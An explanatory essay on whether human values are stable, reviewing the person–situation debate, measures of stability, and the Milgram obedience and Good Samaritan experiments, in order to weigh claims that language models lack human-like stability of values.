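# Are human values stable? The person–situation debate and the comparison between humans and language models

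## What the comparison assumes and what "stable" can mean

Human values are the broad goals that people treat as important, such as security, achievement or benevolence. People usually assume that an adult's values stay fairly steady from year to year, and that they show in behaviour, so that somebody who values honesty will be honest both at the shop till and in an exam. Psychologists have been testing both assumptions for decades.

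The person–situation debate was about whether people's behaviour is explained by their traits, which are lasting tendencies that differ from person to person, or by the situations they are in. It intensified with Walter Mischel's challenge in 1968. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict a person's behaviour poorly at any one moment but well over long periods.

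Some writers on artificial intelligence doubt that language models, the programs behind chat assistants, can have stable values in the way people do. The person–situation debate bears on this comparison because the comparison assumes that people's values are stable.

### The argument

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Each new conversation starts from the same parameters, the numbers that training has set, and carries no trace of earlier conversations unless the surrounding software supplies one. A provider can also run a great many copies at once. The case against human-like stability goes roughly like this:

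1. A human being lives one continuous life and remembers it.
2. That continuity keeps the person's values steady.
3. A language model starts each conversation afresh and runs as many copies at once, so it has no such continuity.
4. Nobody should therefore expect human-like stability of values from a language model.

*The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems model themselves, describes the contrast at length. It says that people typically have a single stream of consciousness, interrupted by sleep. They remember yesterday, expect to be in a similar state tomorrow, and stay much the same beneath their changing moods. An AI can be paused for any length of time, users can roll it back to an earlier point, and it may be dealing with the output of copies it has no memory of. The paper adds that a language model often shifts towards a persona that suits the conversation, "far more than humans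 tend to", but gives no figure for humans. It grants that other people's expectations sway human behaviour too, which is why drug trials are double-blind, and it treats much of the contrast as a matter of design. For example, a law could require a given AI to run on a single robot body and forbid copying or pausing it.

Other work covers only the machine side of the comparison and doesn't show how stable people are. Natangelo (2025) notes that a model rebuilds its context from scratch each time, and proposes a test of whether it remains the same interlocutor across gaps in time. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, name four features that weaken an agent's identity: it keeps no internal state between queries, its outputs are partly random, small changes of wording can alter its answers, and all its inputs and outputs pass through language. They contrast these agents with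 an older kind of AI agent built around a stored state.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on the AI company Anthropic's research blog, make light use of people as a baseline. They discuss a model that was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, answered no, and reversed itself within the same reply. They consider this unlike a person, because people online do not often flip-flop unprompted about simple facts. They are surely right about sums, but this tells us little about values. Their larger theory, which relies more on psychology, is that a chat assistant is something like a character the model has learned to play, and that one can predict what the assistant will do in new situations largely from the character's traits. But if traits predict poorly what a person does next, they will also predict poorly what a faithful imitation of a person does.

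Some people in this literature also question the assumption that humans are stable. A commenter on *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, praises a line suggesting that the idea of a coherent, stable, bounded self arguably fits humans badly and AIs far worse. On that view, humans and AIs differ in degree rather than in kind, so comparing them requires measuring stability in both.

The premise that human values are stable can also become circular. If people count as their "true" values only those that have lasted so far, their values are stable by definition. For example, a woman who leaves her church at thirty but keeps volunteering at its food bank may say that her real value was always kindness. If she had kept her faith and stopped volunteering, she could have said that her real value was always faith. To make the premise testable, somebody has to record people's values first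 and check them again later.

The second step of the argument also claims that continuity of memory produces the stability. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for making software agents' memory more resilient, gives a reason to doubt this. It says that people who lose their episodic memory, the record of particular events, keep their identity as long as their skills, habits and emotional attachments remain. The paper makes this point to show what AI agents lack, since on its account an agent whose memory store is deleted has nothing else to preserve its identity. But the point also weakens the link between remembering one's life and keeping one's character. The paper also says that agents have no equivalent of learned behaviour that works without recall, which seems mistaken, because a model's trained parameters look like exactly that. According to the theory of Marks and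 colleagues, the later stages of training refine the assistant's character, which then appears in one conversation after another although none of them contains a memory of the rest.

Whether a model persists as one individual is a separate question from whether its values are stable, since a person can change his values and still be the same individual. The online essay *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* reads the philosopher Jonathan Birch as assuming that a thing persists only while enough of the same physical processes continue. No persona would last by that criterion, because different machines in different data centres do a model's work. A traveller whose body a teletransporter destroyed and rebuilt on Mars would not persist either. But the replica would presumably want what the traveller wanted, so values can stay the same even when the individual does not persist.

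### Traits, values and the correlation coefficient

The claim that humans are stable cannot be tested until it is clear what is supposed to stay the same. A trait, such as talkativeness, is a lasting tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way, and it varies between people. A value is a broad goal that a person treats as important, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Behaviour is what the person observably does. The situation is anything in the person's circumstances at the time that may affect the behaviour, such as who is watching, how difficult it would be to help, or how late it is. Stable answers to a questionnaire do not prove stable behaviour, because someone can give benevolence the same high rating for twenty years and still walk past a stranger in trouble.

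Most of the evidence on people comes in the form of correlation coefficients. A correlation coefficient, written *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take each person's distance from the group's average on the first measure, multiply it by the same person's distance from the average on the second, and add up the products. Then divide by a quantity that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

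$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here *x* and *y* are a person's two scores, and the bars mark the averages. A value of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means the two scores have no straight-line relation.

Intermediate correlations are easy to misjudge. Suppose scores follow the usual bell curve and two people are picked at random. At an *r* of 0.5, the person who scored higher the first time will also score higher the second time in two cases out of three. At 0.3, this happens in about six cases out of ten, compared with five for a coin toss. Researchers often square the coefficient to get the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which at 0.3 is only 9 per cent.

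### Five things called stability

Suppose an observer watches five people on ten occasions when they have time to spare and ten when they are in a hurry, and counts how often each person stops to help somebody. The last column of the table shows an alternative outcome for the hurried occasions, with the same five scores assigned to the five people in reverse order.

| | Unhurried | Hurried | Hurried, alternative outcome |
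|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Carla | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Eva | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 6.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Correlation with unhurried | | 1 | −0.98 |

Hurry has a large effect here, lowering the average from 6.6 to 3.6. A shift in a whole group's average is called a mean-level change. If stability means acting the same way in every situation, these five people are unstable.

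The correlation, however, is perfect, because each person keeps the same distance from each situation's average. Ann, for example, is 2.4 above the average when there is time and 2.4 above it in a hurry. The products of each person's two distances add up to 17.2, as do the squared distances in each column, so the correlation is 17.2 divided by 17.2, or 1. The people who help more in one kind of situation also help more in the other, which psychologists call cross-situational consistency. A strong effect of the situation and perfect consistency of persons can therefore occur in the same data.

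In the alternative outcome, the average falls by the same amount, but Ann, who was the most helpful of the five when unhurried, becomes the least helpful. An experiment that puts each participant in only one condition gives only the two averages, so it cannot distinguish between these outcomes. This limits what we can conclude about character from experiments such as Milgram's on obedience, even when their results are dramatic.

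Temporal stability is also a correlation, but it measures a different property. To measure it, the observer would return a year later, watch the same people on ten more unhurried occasions, and check whether Ann still came first and Eva last. Only the time would change, not the situation. People might show high temporal stability but low consistency across situations if each had settled habits for particular circumstances that did not carry over to new ones. Both correlations measure rank-order stability, which is how well people keep their standing relative to one another, so a report of "high rank-order stability" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers varied the time or the situation.

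Ipsative stability is the degree to which a person's own ordering of values stays the same, which none of these measures captures. It can fall sharply even when rank-order stability is perfect. For example, three neighbours might all rate benevolence at 5 on a seven-point scale and rate security at 4.5, 4 and 3.5 respectively. If each adds 2 points to security after a run of burglaries, their order on security stays the same and the correlation between their old and new security ratings is 1, but all three now rank security above benevolence instead of below it. Most people would say that the neighbours' values had changed.

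The remaining sense of "stable" concerns the single act, such as whether Ben will stop for this stranger now. People helped on 51 of the hundred occasions in the table (leaving aside the alternative outcome), so an observer who knew nothing else and always guessed "helps" would be right 51 times. If she guessed the likelier outcome each time, she would be right 65 times knowing only whether the person was in a hurry, 67 times knowing only who the person was, and 69 times knowing both. So although these people have perfect cross-situational consistency, an observer who knows each one's full record still gets nearly a third of their individual acts wrong.

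The argument from continuity treats several of these senses as one. Having one life and one memory should, if it steadies anything, steady the order of a person's own priorities, or perhaps their standing relative to other people over the years. Complaints about models, however, are mostly about changes of behaviour across situations, such as an answer that changes with the wording of a question or a persona that shifts to suit the conversation. Ann and Eva behave differently when they are in a hurry, too. Memory can also make people look more stable than they are, since someone who fills in a questionnaire twice may remember the earlier answers and repeat them.

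Stability is also measured differently in humans and models. Perrier and Bennett's persistence score takes an agent's descriptions of its identity and goals from successive sessions, measures how far each is from the next, and scales the result by the largest distance between any two. With only two sessions, almost any difference gives a score close to zero, because the only distance is also the largest. The score compares an agent with itself, whereas a correlation between persons requires a group, and a single model has no rank. To report a model's rank-order stability, a researcher first has to choose the comparison group, which could be other models or the various characters that one model can play.

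## Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments on whether a situation can make people act against their values. Between August 1961 and May 1962, he tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when a scientist told them to continue. In his most famous versions, about two thirds went as far as the equipment allowed.

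### The procedure

In June 1961 Milgram advertised in a Connecticut newspaper for people to take part in a study of memory, at $4 for an hour. He wanted factory workers, barbers, businessmen and others, and asked for no particular education, according to Correio Braziliense's *As lições chocantes de um experimento infame sobre obediência* (2026). Each man who came to the laboratory met an experimenter and a second man who appeared to be another volunteer. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, describes what happened next in the version that became Milgram's standard:

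1. The two men drew lots for the roles of "teacher" and "learner". Milgram had rigged the draw so that the real volunteer always became the teacher. The learner was an actor.
2. The experimenter strapped the learner into an electric chair while the teacher looked on. The learner mentioned a mild heart condition, and the experimenter replied that the shocks were painful but not dangerous.
3. In the next room, the teacher sat down at a machine with thirty switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels began at "slight shock" and ended, after "danger: severe shock", with "XXX". The teacher received a sample shock of 45 volts.
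4. The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to give a shock, each one 15 volts stronger than the last.
5. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prods to use, each firmer than the one before. He began with a polite request to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was essential. The last prod was "You have no other choice, you must go on".

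The learner received no shocks, and the teacher heard recorded protests through the wall. At 150 volts the learner complained about his heart and first asked to be released. At 300 volts he refused to go on answering, and from then on he screamed. After 345 volts he fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. Milgram classed teachers as obedient if they completed the experiment by giving three shocks at 450 volts.

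In this version 65 per cent of participants completed it. The same share, 26 of 40 men, did so in Milgram's first official experiment, where the teacher heard no voice, only kicks against the wall at 300 and 315 volts. Yale psychology students had predicted that only 1.2 per cent would obey fully, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*. Psychiatrists who read a description of a closely related version predicted an even lower rate, about one person in 800.

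However, Milgram had adjusted the situation to produce a high figure, so the 65 per cent does not measure what share of people are obedient by nature. Russell found in the archives that Milgram wanted his first experiment to "maximize obedience", since nobody would be surprised if people refused to torture a stranger. In his last pilot study, the teacher could neither see nor hear the learner, and nearly everyone continued to the end. Milgram then added the kicks on the wall, because a rate close to 100 per cent would have left him no room to measure what raised or lowered it.

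### How far the situation moved people

Milgram ran 23 conditions in all, most with 40 participants and the rest with 20. The table shows some of them, with counts that *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked against his handwritten data sheets.

| What Milgram changed | Went to 450 volts | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Another "teacher" presses the switches, participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
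| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5 |
| Standard version, learner has heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner's voice audible, no mention of heart trouble at the start | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
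| Experimenter leaves and can only be telephoned | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Participant chooses the shock level | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

*Obedience to Authority*, a teaching chapter by Uzelac and Yang, gives the full range of obedience rates as 0 to 92.5 per cent. The zero comes from two further conditions in which going on meant defying the experimenter. In one, the experimenter urged the teacher to stop while the learner asked him to continue, and in the other, the experimenter and learner swapped roles. None of the 40 participants in these conditions went to 450 volts, which was what the experimenter wanted.

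Haslam and his co-authors left these two conditions out and pooled the other 21, which had 740 participants. Of these, 323 (43.6 per cent) went to the end, so most people across the programme refused. That figure depends on which conditions Milgram chose, just as the 65 per cent does, but it corrects the common impression that most participants obeyed. The ten social psychology textbooks that the researchers checked referred, on average, to fewer than eight of the conditions, and nine conditions appeared in none of the books.

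The three then coded each condition on 14 features and ran a logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each feature changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome when the others are held constant. Eight features predicted whether participants continued to the maximum shock. Participants were less likely to continue when the learner was nearer to them, when they knew him, when they gave the shocks themselves, and when fellow teachers refused. They were also less likely to continue when the experimenter was out of the room, let them choose the shock level, or disagreed with a second experimenter. Unexpectedly, obedience was somewhat higher when an apparent fellow volunteer was in charge instead of a scientist. Haslam and colleagues suspect that overlap between the features produced this last result, since a simple comparison showed no such difference.

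Other features, including the participant's sex, the learner's heart trouble, and the move from Yale to Bridgeport, made no reliable difference once the analysis took account of the rest. Samples of 40 are too small for the lower obedience rate at Bridgeport to show much on its own, though writers on Milgram often cite it as evidence that Yale's prestige mattered. When Milgram reran his standard version with different actors, the rate was 50 per cent instead of 65, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

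Packer's meta-analysis of eight of the conditions, *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, examined when participants refused to continue. In all eight, they were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. Conditions with less obedience overall had more refusals at 150 volts, but not more at any other voltage. Refusal showed no such link with the learner's growing expressions of pain. In the standard version, 26 of the 40 participants reached the end, and seven of the 14 who refused stopped at or before 150 volts.

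Packer concludes that those who refused believed the learner's right to withdraw overrode the experimenter's orders. If so, they were applying a principle about consent, and more screaming gave them no new reason to stop. In a relevant condition of Milgram's, the learner announced at the start that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 participants still went to the end. That rate is lower than in the standard version, but the announcement had no reliable effect in the regression.

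### What the design can show

Milgram tested each person in only one condition, so his experiments measured mean-level change, for which they provide strong evidence. Moving the learner from the next room to the teacher's side, and having the teacher hold the learner's hand down, cut the obedience rate from 62.5 to 30 per cent.

Suppose he could have put the same 1,000 men through both conditions, without the first session affecting the second. About 625 would have gone to the end with the learner next door, and about 300 with the learner beside them. All of the 300 might be among the 625. In that case the men would have kept their order, and the most compliant would have been the most compliant in both rooms. It is also arithmetically possible that none of the 300 are among the 625, so that every man who forced the learner's hand onto the plate would have refused when a wall stood between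 them. That would be very strange, but nothing in Milgram's numbers excludes it. The two extremes correspond to correlations of about 0.51 and −0.85 between the conditions. (The upper figure stays below 1 because the rates differ, so some men have to obey in one room and refuse in the other even if everybody keeps his place in the order.)

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people act the same way in every situation, but they are not evidence for or against cross-situational consistency. They also don't measure temporal stability, because each participant went through the procedure only once. Some philosophers have drawn much stronger conclusions about character from these results, and a later section discusses their argument.

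The obedience rates record what participants did but include no measure of what they valued before the experiment. Testing whether values guide behaviour would require both.

### Who refused

In the standard version, 14 of 40 participants refused to continue, although they heard the same recordings in the same laboratory as the others. Milgram's own theory was that people who enter a hierarchy shift into an "agentic state", seeing themselves as instruments of somebody else's wishes and no longer feeling responsible. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that a theory based on the experimenter's status cannot explain why some people in the same situation refused him.

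Those who obeyed and those who refused may have been different sorts of people, and researchers have tried to find out how they differed. Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, ran a shortened version of the experiment in 2009 and measured participants' empathy and desire for control. Uzelac and Yang report that neither had more than a very small effect on obedience. This is weak evidence against the influence of traits, because Burger recorded only one yes-or-no decision from each person, and a single act often goes against a person's record, as the table of five imaginary helpers in the previous section showed. He had also screened out people who might react badly to the experience, which may have removed some of those most likely to refuse.

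Evidence from outside the laboratory gives more support to the view that traits matter, but it is less rigorous. iefimerida's *Το διάσημο πείραμα του Μίλγκραμ ξανά*, a Greek account of a BBC feature, reports that childhood role models, such as parents who helped others, seem to be decisive in whether people learn to resist immoral orders. If this claim depends on what people recall about their parents, it may be biased, because people who once defied an order have good reason to remember their parents that way.

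Laura Niemi has found that people who strongly endorse authority and traditional hierarchy are more likely to think that victims deserve their misfortune. She reports this in *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, a Scientific American article written with Edouard Machery and John Doris. Milgram observed a similar reaction in one participant, who was "disgusted" that the learner would not cooperate. But Niemi's finding is about blaming victims, and it does not show that people with these values would obey more often in Milgram's experiments.

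A single refusal doesn't establish a lasting trait. A participant who stopped at 150 volts might have continued on another day. To find out whether the refusal reflected his character, an experimenter would have to test the same people several times, but Milgram's deception could work only once on each person.

### Did they believe in the shocks?

Orne and Holland argued in 1968 that participants would have known, if only vaguely, that Yale would not allow an experimenter to injure anyone. If participants saw through the deception, going to 450 volts did not violate their values. Milgram replied that 80.1 per cent of participants later said they had believed the shocks were "fully" or "probably" real.

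Gina Perry, a psychologist who has worked extensively in Milgram's archive, thinks only about half of the participants really believed the shocks were real, according to Gizmodo. The two estimates may differ largely in how they treat people who answered "probably". *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) also used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at lower voltages on average than those who did not. If belief had made no difference, this pattern would appear in 18 or more of the 23 variations only about once in 190 times.

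Niemi, Machery and Doris examined Milgram's data and found that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. They also ask why participants became so upset if they knew the shocks were fake. Some plainly did not know this, even after the experiment. Milgram told most participants afterwards only that the machine was built for small animals and that the shocks had been less severe than they seemed. Russell describes one man who checked the obituaries in case he had helped to kill the learner.

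The two camps disagree partly because all of this evidence comes from what people said afterwards. A man who has just pressed the 450-volt switch has a strong motive to say he never believed the shocks were real, and the recordings contain many such explanations. Murata's figures could therefore mean that doubt led people to continue, or that people who had continued claimed doubt to justify it, and probably both happened.

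Russell and Gregory reply that, whatever participants believed, the wall and the acting were good enough that none of them could be certain the shocks were fake, and an uncertain person who continues is risking someone else's safety. They cite a participant whose friend was the learner. He told the experimenter that he didn't believe in the shocks, but when asked why he didn't just continue, he answered, "I can't take that chance."

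This seems right, and it means that doubt does not excuse everyone who went to the end. But a man who is almost certain the screams are faked takes a much smaller risk with another person than one who thinks they are real. The 65 per cent includes both kinds of participant, so it overstates how many people knowingly set aside a concern for the learner. Nobody can now establish by how much. Gizmodo reports Perry's guess that about a third would go on even if they believed the screams were real.

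### The script and the replications

Milgram's experimenter did not behave the same way throughout, although the comparisons between conditions depend on his having done so. Archive researchers found that he repeated prods, used them out of order, and made up new ones. In one session he left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to continue. Perry noticed that the experimenter ended sessions after the fourth prod in the early conditions, as the script required, but became more insistent later. In the condition with female participants, one of the last, he told one woman 26 times to continue. The women's obedience rate was 65 per cent, the same as the men's in the standard version, but the pressure was so unequal that the match is little evidence about whether the sexes differ.

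Against this objection, defenders can point to similar results from other researchers who worked only from Milgram's published outline. Niemi, Machery and Doris count 20 replications, some closer to the original than others. In one, participants harassed job applicants with negative comments until the applicants failed a test and lost their chance of the job. On a French television game show, contestants shocked each other in front of an audience, and 80 per cent gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

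Burger's 2009 replication is the most careful of those with published safeguards. He stopped every session soon after 150 volts, told participants several times that they could leave and keep their money, and had a clinical psychologist act as experimenter. Seventy per cent were prepared to go past 150 volts. This should be compared with the 82.5 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past the same point, and the difference was not statistically significant. News reports tend to compare it with Milgram's 65 per cent instead, which makes people look slightly more obedient than in 1961. In Poland in 2015, Doliński, Grzyb and their colleagues used Burger's method, and 90 per cent of participants went to the end of the shortened scale.

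In Burger's study, participants who had first watched somebody else refuse obeyed as often as those who had seen no refusal, whereas in Milgram's experiment two defiant fellow teachers reduced obedience to 10 per cent. Although Burger used only one rebel and Milgram used two, the discrepancy suggests that the broad finding of high obedience is more reliable than findings about how any particular change to the situation affects it.

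### Distress and the values people kept

Hardly anyone went to 450 volts calmly. Participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and laughed nervously, and some tried to help the learner avoid a shock by stressing the right answer when reading out the choices. *Analysis of audio recordings sheds new light on Stanley Milgram's famous obedience experiment* (Dolan, 2016) summarises a study of 117 of the original recordings, which found that both obedient and defiant participants tried to resist the experimenter. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, only one in forty went to 450 volts.

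The natural reading is that the participants who obeyed valued the learner's welfare throughout but did not act on it. If Milgram had given them a questionnaire about benevolence the day before and the day after, he might well have found no change. On this view, the experiments show a gap between values and behaviour, but they do not show that the values themselves are unstable.

Some psychologists go further and say that participants were acting on a value when they continued. According to the theory of "engaged followership", they continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims. Business Insider's *A Yale psychologist asked people to give strangers electric shocks* quotes Alex Haslam (not the Haslam of the 2014 synthesis), who helped develop the theory and describes participants as torn between two moral demands. He notes that they tended to go along with the prod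 that appealed to the needs of the experiment, but typically refused after being told they had no choice. If participants were simply obeying orders, the most direct order should have been the most effective.

A recent study of the tapes makes this theory harder to accept. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 complete sessions and checked whether the teacher carried out all five steps for each shock, from reading the question to giving the correct answer. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the obedient participants followed the procedure throughout. They broke it in 48.4 per cent of their shock sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was still screaming and could not have heard it. Those who eventually refused broke it in 30.6 per cent of the sequences they completed. Timing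 may explain part of this gap, because violations increased along with the protests, and people who left early missed the worst of the protests. Even so, participants who cared about the memory experiment would have made sure the learner could hear the questions.

Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the experimenter's silence about these violations helped to coerce people into continuing. They admit that they cannot determine motives from the tapes, and that participants may have been too anxious to follow the rules. Participants may also have rushed through the questions to end an unbearable hour sooner, which fits the idea that a value was overridden better than the idea that they were devoted to science.

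Emilie Caspar, a psychologist at Ghent University, has evidence that orders may weaken people's concern for a victim as well as override it. Her experiments use real but tolerable shocks, and she uses brain imaging to compare people who give them under orders with people who decide freely. iefimerida reports that regions associated with empathy and guilt are less active under orders. Even if this finding holds up, and people feel less concern while the orders last, it would not follow that their values had changed. One young woman in the Polish replication burst into tears afterwards and said she had only now realised she was someone who does what she is told.

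## The Good Samaritan study and the experiments on trivial influences

Milgram's participants usually had a scientist in the room telling them to go on. In December 1970 the Princeton psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson applied much milder pressure by telling some theology students that they were late. Nine of the ten students who heard this did nothing to help a man slumped in a doorway on their route.

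Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, based their experiment on a parable in Luke's Gospel. Robbers leave a man half dead by the road. A priest and a Levite, who served in the temple, walk past him, and a Samaritan, a religious outcast, stops to help. Darley and Batson guessed that the priest and the Levite were thinking about religious matters and had appointments to keep, while the Samaritan had fewer people waiting for him. They therefore varied what the students in their experiment were thinking about and how much of a hurry they were in. They also measured in what way each student was religious, since the parable seems to contrast two kinds of piety.

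### The man in the alley

Darley and Batson had 67 students at Princeton Theological Seminary fill in questionnaires about their religion. They used the answers to score how far each student saw religion as a means to other ends, as an end in itself, and as a quest, or continuing search for meaning in life. They scheduled 47 of these students for a second session and analyzed the results of 40, leaving out four who had become suspicious and three for whom the procedure had gone wrong.

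Each student came alone and read a short text on which he would give a three-to-five-minute talk. Some read the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others read a passage about jobs that suit seminary graduates. An assistant then sent the student to the building next door to record the talk. In the low-hurry condition, the assistant said the people there would be ready in a few minutes. In the intermediate condition, he said they were ready now. In the high-hurry condition, he looked at his watch and told the student he was late and people had been expecting him a few minutes ago.

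The way led through an alley where an actor sat in a doorway with his head down and his eyes closed. He coughed twice and groaned as the student went by. If the student stopped, the man explained that he had a respiratory condition, had just taken a pill, and only needed to rest. The actor, who did not know which condition a student was in, rated what the student did:

- 0: did not notice that the man might need help
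- 1: noticed, but offered no help
- 2: did not stop, but helped indirectly, for instance by telling somebody in the next building
- 3: stopped and asked whether he needed help
- 4: insisted on taking him inside, then left him
- 5: refused to leave him, or insisted on taking him elsewhere, such as to the infirmary or for a coffee

In some cases the researchers could distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1 only by using a questionnaire that the students filled in after their talks. They counted any score of 2 or more as help.

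Sixteen of the 40 students helped. The rate was 63 per cent among those in no hurry, 45 per cent in the intermediate group and 10 per cent among those who thought they were late. The three religious scores had almost no correlation with whether a student helped (−0.03, −0.03 and 0.06).

The religious scores did seem to be related to how the 16 helpers helped. Those who scored high on religion as a quest tended to offer more tentative help and to take the man's word that he was all right (*r* = −0.53 with the amount of help). Those who held firmly to traditional Protestant doctrine were more likely to score a 5 (*r* = 0.63). Some of these helpers stayed until the man had asked them several times to go, while the actor grew more and more worried that the next student would arrive. Darley and Batson first called this kind of help "rigid", then decided it was safer to call it different. They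 suggest that people decide instantly whether to help, a decision the situation is likely to control, whereas deciding how to help takes longer and gives personality time to have an effect.

The evidence for this idea is thin. With 16 people, the true correlation behind that −0.53 could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and −0.81. The researchers also tried several scales and more than one way of scoring the help before finding this result, and each extra combination raises the chance that one will look impressive by luck.

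### What forty students can show

Darley and Batson did not report the sizes of their six groups, but only one set of sizes fits the averages they did report. Most of the numbers of helpers also follow from the averages. For example, the five unhurried students with the parable averaged 3.8 points, for a total of 19. Three helpers with 5 points each and two non-helpers with 1 point each would total only 17, so at least four of the five must have helped. The three unhurried students with the careers text had 5 points in total, so at least one of them must have helped. Since five unhurried students helped altogether, four had the parable and one had the careers text. The same reasoning gives the remaining numbers of helpers, except where two possibilities remain.

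| Students who helped | Parable | Careers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hurry | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 8 |
| Intermediate hurry | 5 or 6 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 12 | 10 of 22 |
| High hurry | 0 or 1 of 4 | 0 or 1 of 6 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 10 of 19 | 6 of 21 | 16 of 40 |

So the 63 per cent is five people, and the 10 per cent is one. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If the study were repeated many times, 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, gives intervals of 31 to 86 per cent for the unhurried students, 27 to 65 per cent for the intermediate group, and 2 to 40 per cent for the hurried ones. The interval for the difference between the unhurried and hurried groups is 8 to 78 percentage points.

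Hurry very probably reduced helping, but the study provides little evidence of how much. The claim that unhurried students were "six times as likely to help" depends on only one hurried student having helped. If one more had, the ratio would have been three.

The study is almost as famous for its claim about the topic of the talk. *Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006), a philosopher's defence of the traditional idea of character, repeats the usual account that it made no difference whether a student was about to speak on the parable. *Take Time to Be a Good Samaritan* (Lyons-Padilla), a summary for the general public, leaves out the careers group and describes all 67 students as preparing to talk about the parable.

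Of the students assigned the parable, 53 per cent helped, against 29 per cent of the others. Darley and Batson reported that this gap was not statistically significant. If the topic had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in more than one study in twenty. For the gap on their graded scale, the figure is about one study in nine. The confidence interval for the difference in percentages runs from −6 to 49 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a very large one.

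If the true rates were exactly 53 and 29 per cent, a study of this size would have only about a one-in-three chance of producing a significant difference. An 80 per cent chance would have required about 60 students in each group instead of about 20.

Darley and Batson noted that the results leaned towards the parable increasing helping, and in places they said only that the effect was not significant. Elsewhere they wrote that thinking about the Good Samaritan "did not increase helping", and they treated their prediction of no effect as confirmed. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald disputed this conclusion in a 1975 comment. Inferring no effect from a non-significant result is a common mistake. Aczel et al. (2018) checked non-significant results and found that researchers had made this mistake with 72 per cent of them, and that fewer than 5 per cent were strong evidence of no effect.

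The most likely reading of the table is that the parable did make students more helpful, at least when they had time. The irony that made the study famous also rests on very few people. Darley and Batson report that on "several occasions" a student on his way to speak about the parable stepped over the man, but only four of the students they analysed were both preparing that talk and thought they were late.

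The same caution applies to the finding about religion, which people often cite as evidence that character does not matter. With 40 people, an observed correlation of −0.03 is compatible with true values from about −0.34 to 0.28. The correlation between hurry and helping was −0.37, with an interval from −0.61 to −0.07. The two ranges overlap, so the study cannot establish that hurry matters more than a student's kind of religion. Seminary students may also resemble one another in piety, which would make any link with piety harder to see, and each student had only one chance to show how helpful he was. The questionnaires also measured styles of faith rather than how much a student valued helping strangers.

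Darley and Batson, like Milgram, put each person in only one condition, so their results cannot show whether the seminarians who stopped when they had time would also have been the most likely to stop when they were in a hurry.

### Callous, torn or unaware

Darley and Batson doubted that the seminary students who walked past a groaning man did so because they cared little about strangers, and offered two other explanations.

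One explanation is that the hurried students did not take in what they saw. In interviews afterwards, nearly all of them mentioned that the man, on reflection, might have needed help, but many had apparently not realized this as they passed him. A Macmillan social psychology textbook also attributes the result to a failure to notice that anything is wrong.

The printed averages allow a rough check. The ten hurried students scored 7 points in total, 4 in the parable group and 3 in the careers group, and exactly one of them helped. Given these totals, about half of the nine who did not help (between four and six) must have scored 0, meaning they had not registered a possible need. The other three to five had registered it and kept walking. The averages do not show whether failing to notice was less common among unhurried students who passed by, so we cannot conclude from them that hurry caused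 it.

The other explanation is that students who did notice felt torn. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, so stopping to help meant letting the experimenter down. Some of these students seemed anxious when they arrived. Darley and Batson attribute their failure to stop to "conflict, rather than callousness". On this reading, a student who kept walking acted on a value, much as engaged followership theory holds that Milgram's participants served the aims of science.

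But the scoring makes it hard to believe that conflict explains everything. A student scored 2 if he walked on and then told somebody about the man. The first person he met in the next building was a secretary, and telling her would have taken a few seconds and kept nobody waiting. A student torn between two duties would have had good reason to do it. Yet only one of the ten hurried students helped at all, directly or indirectly, so at least three of them noticed a man who might be ill, walked past, and told nobody.

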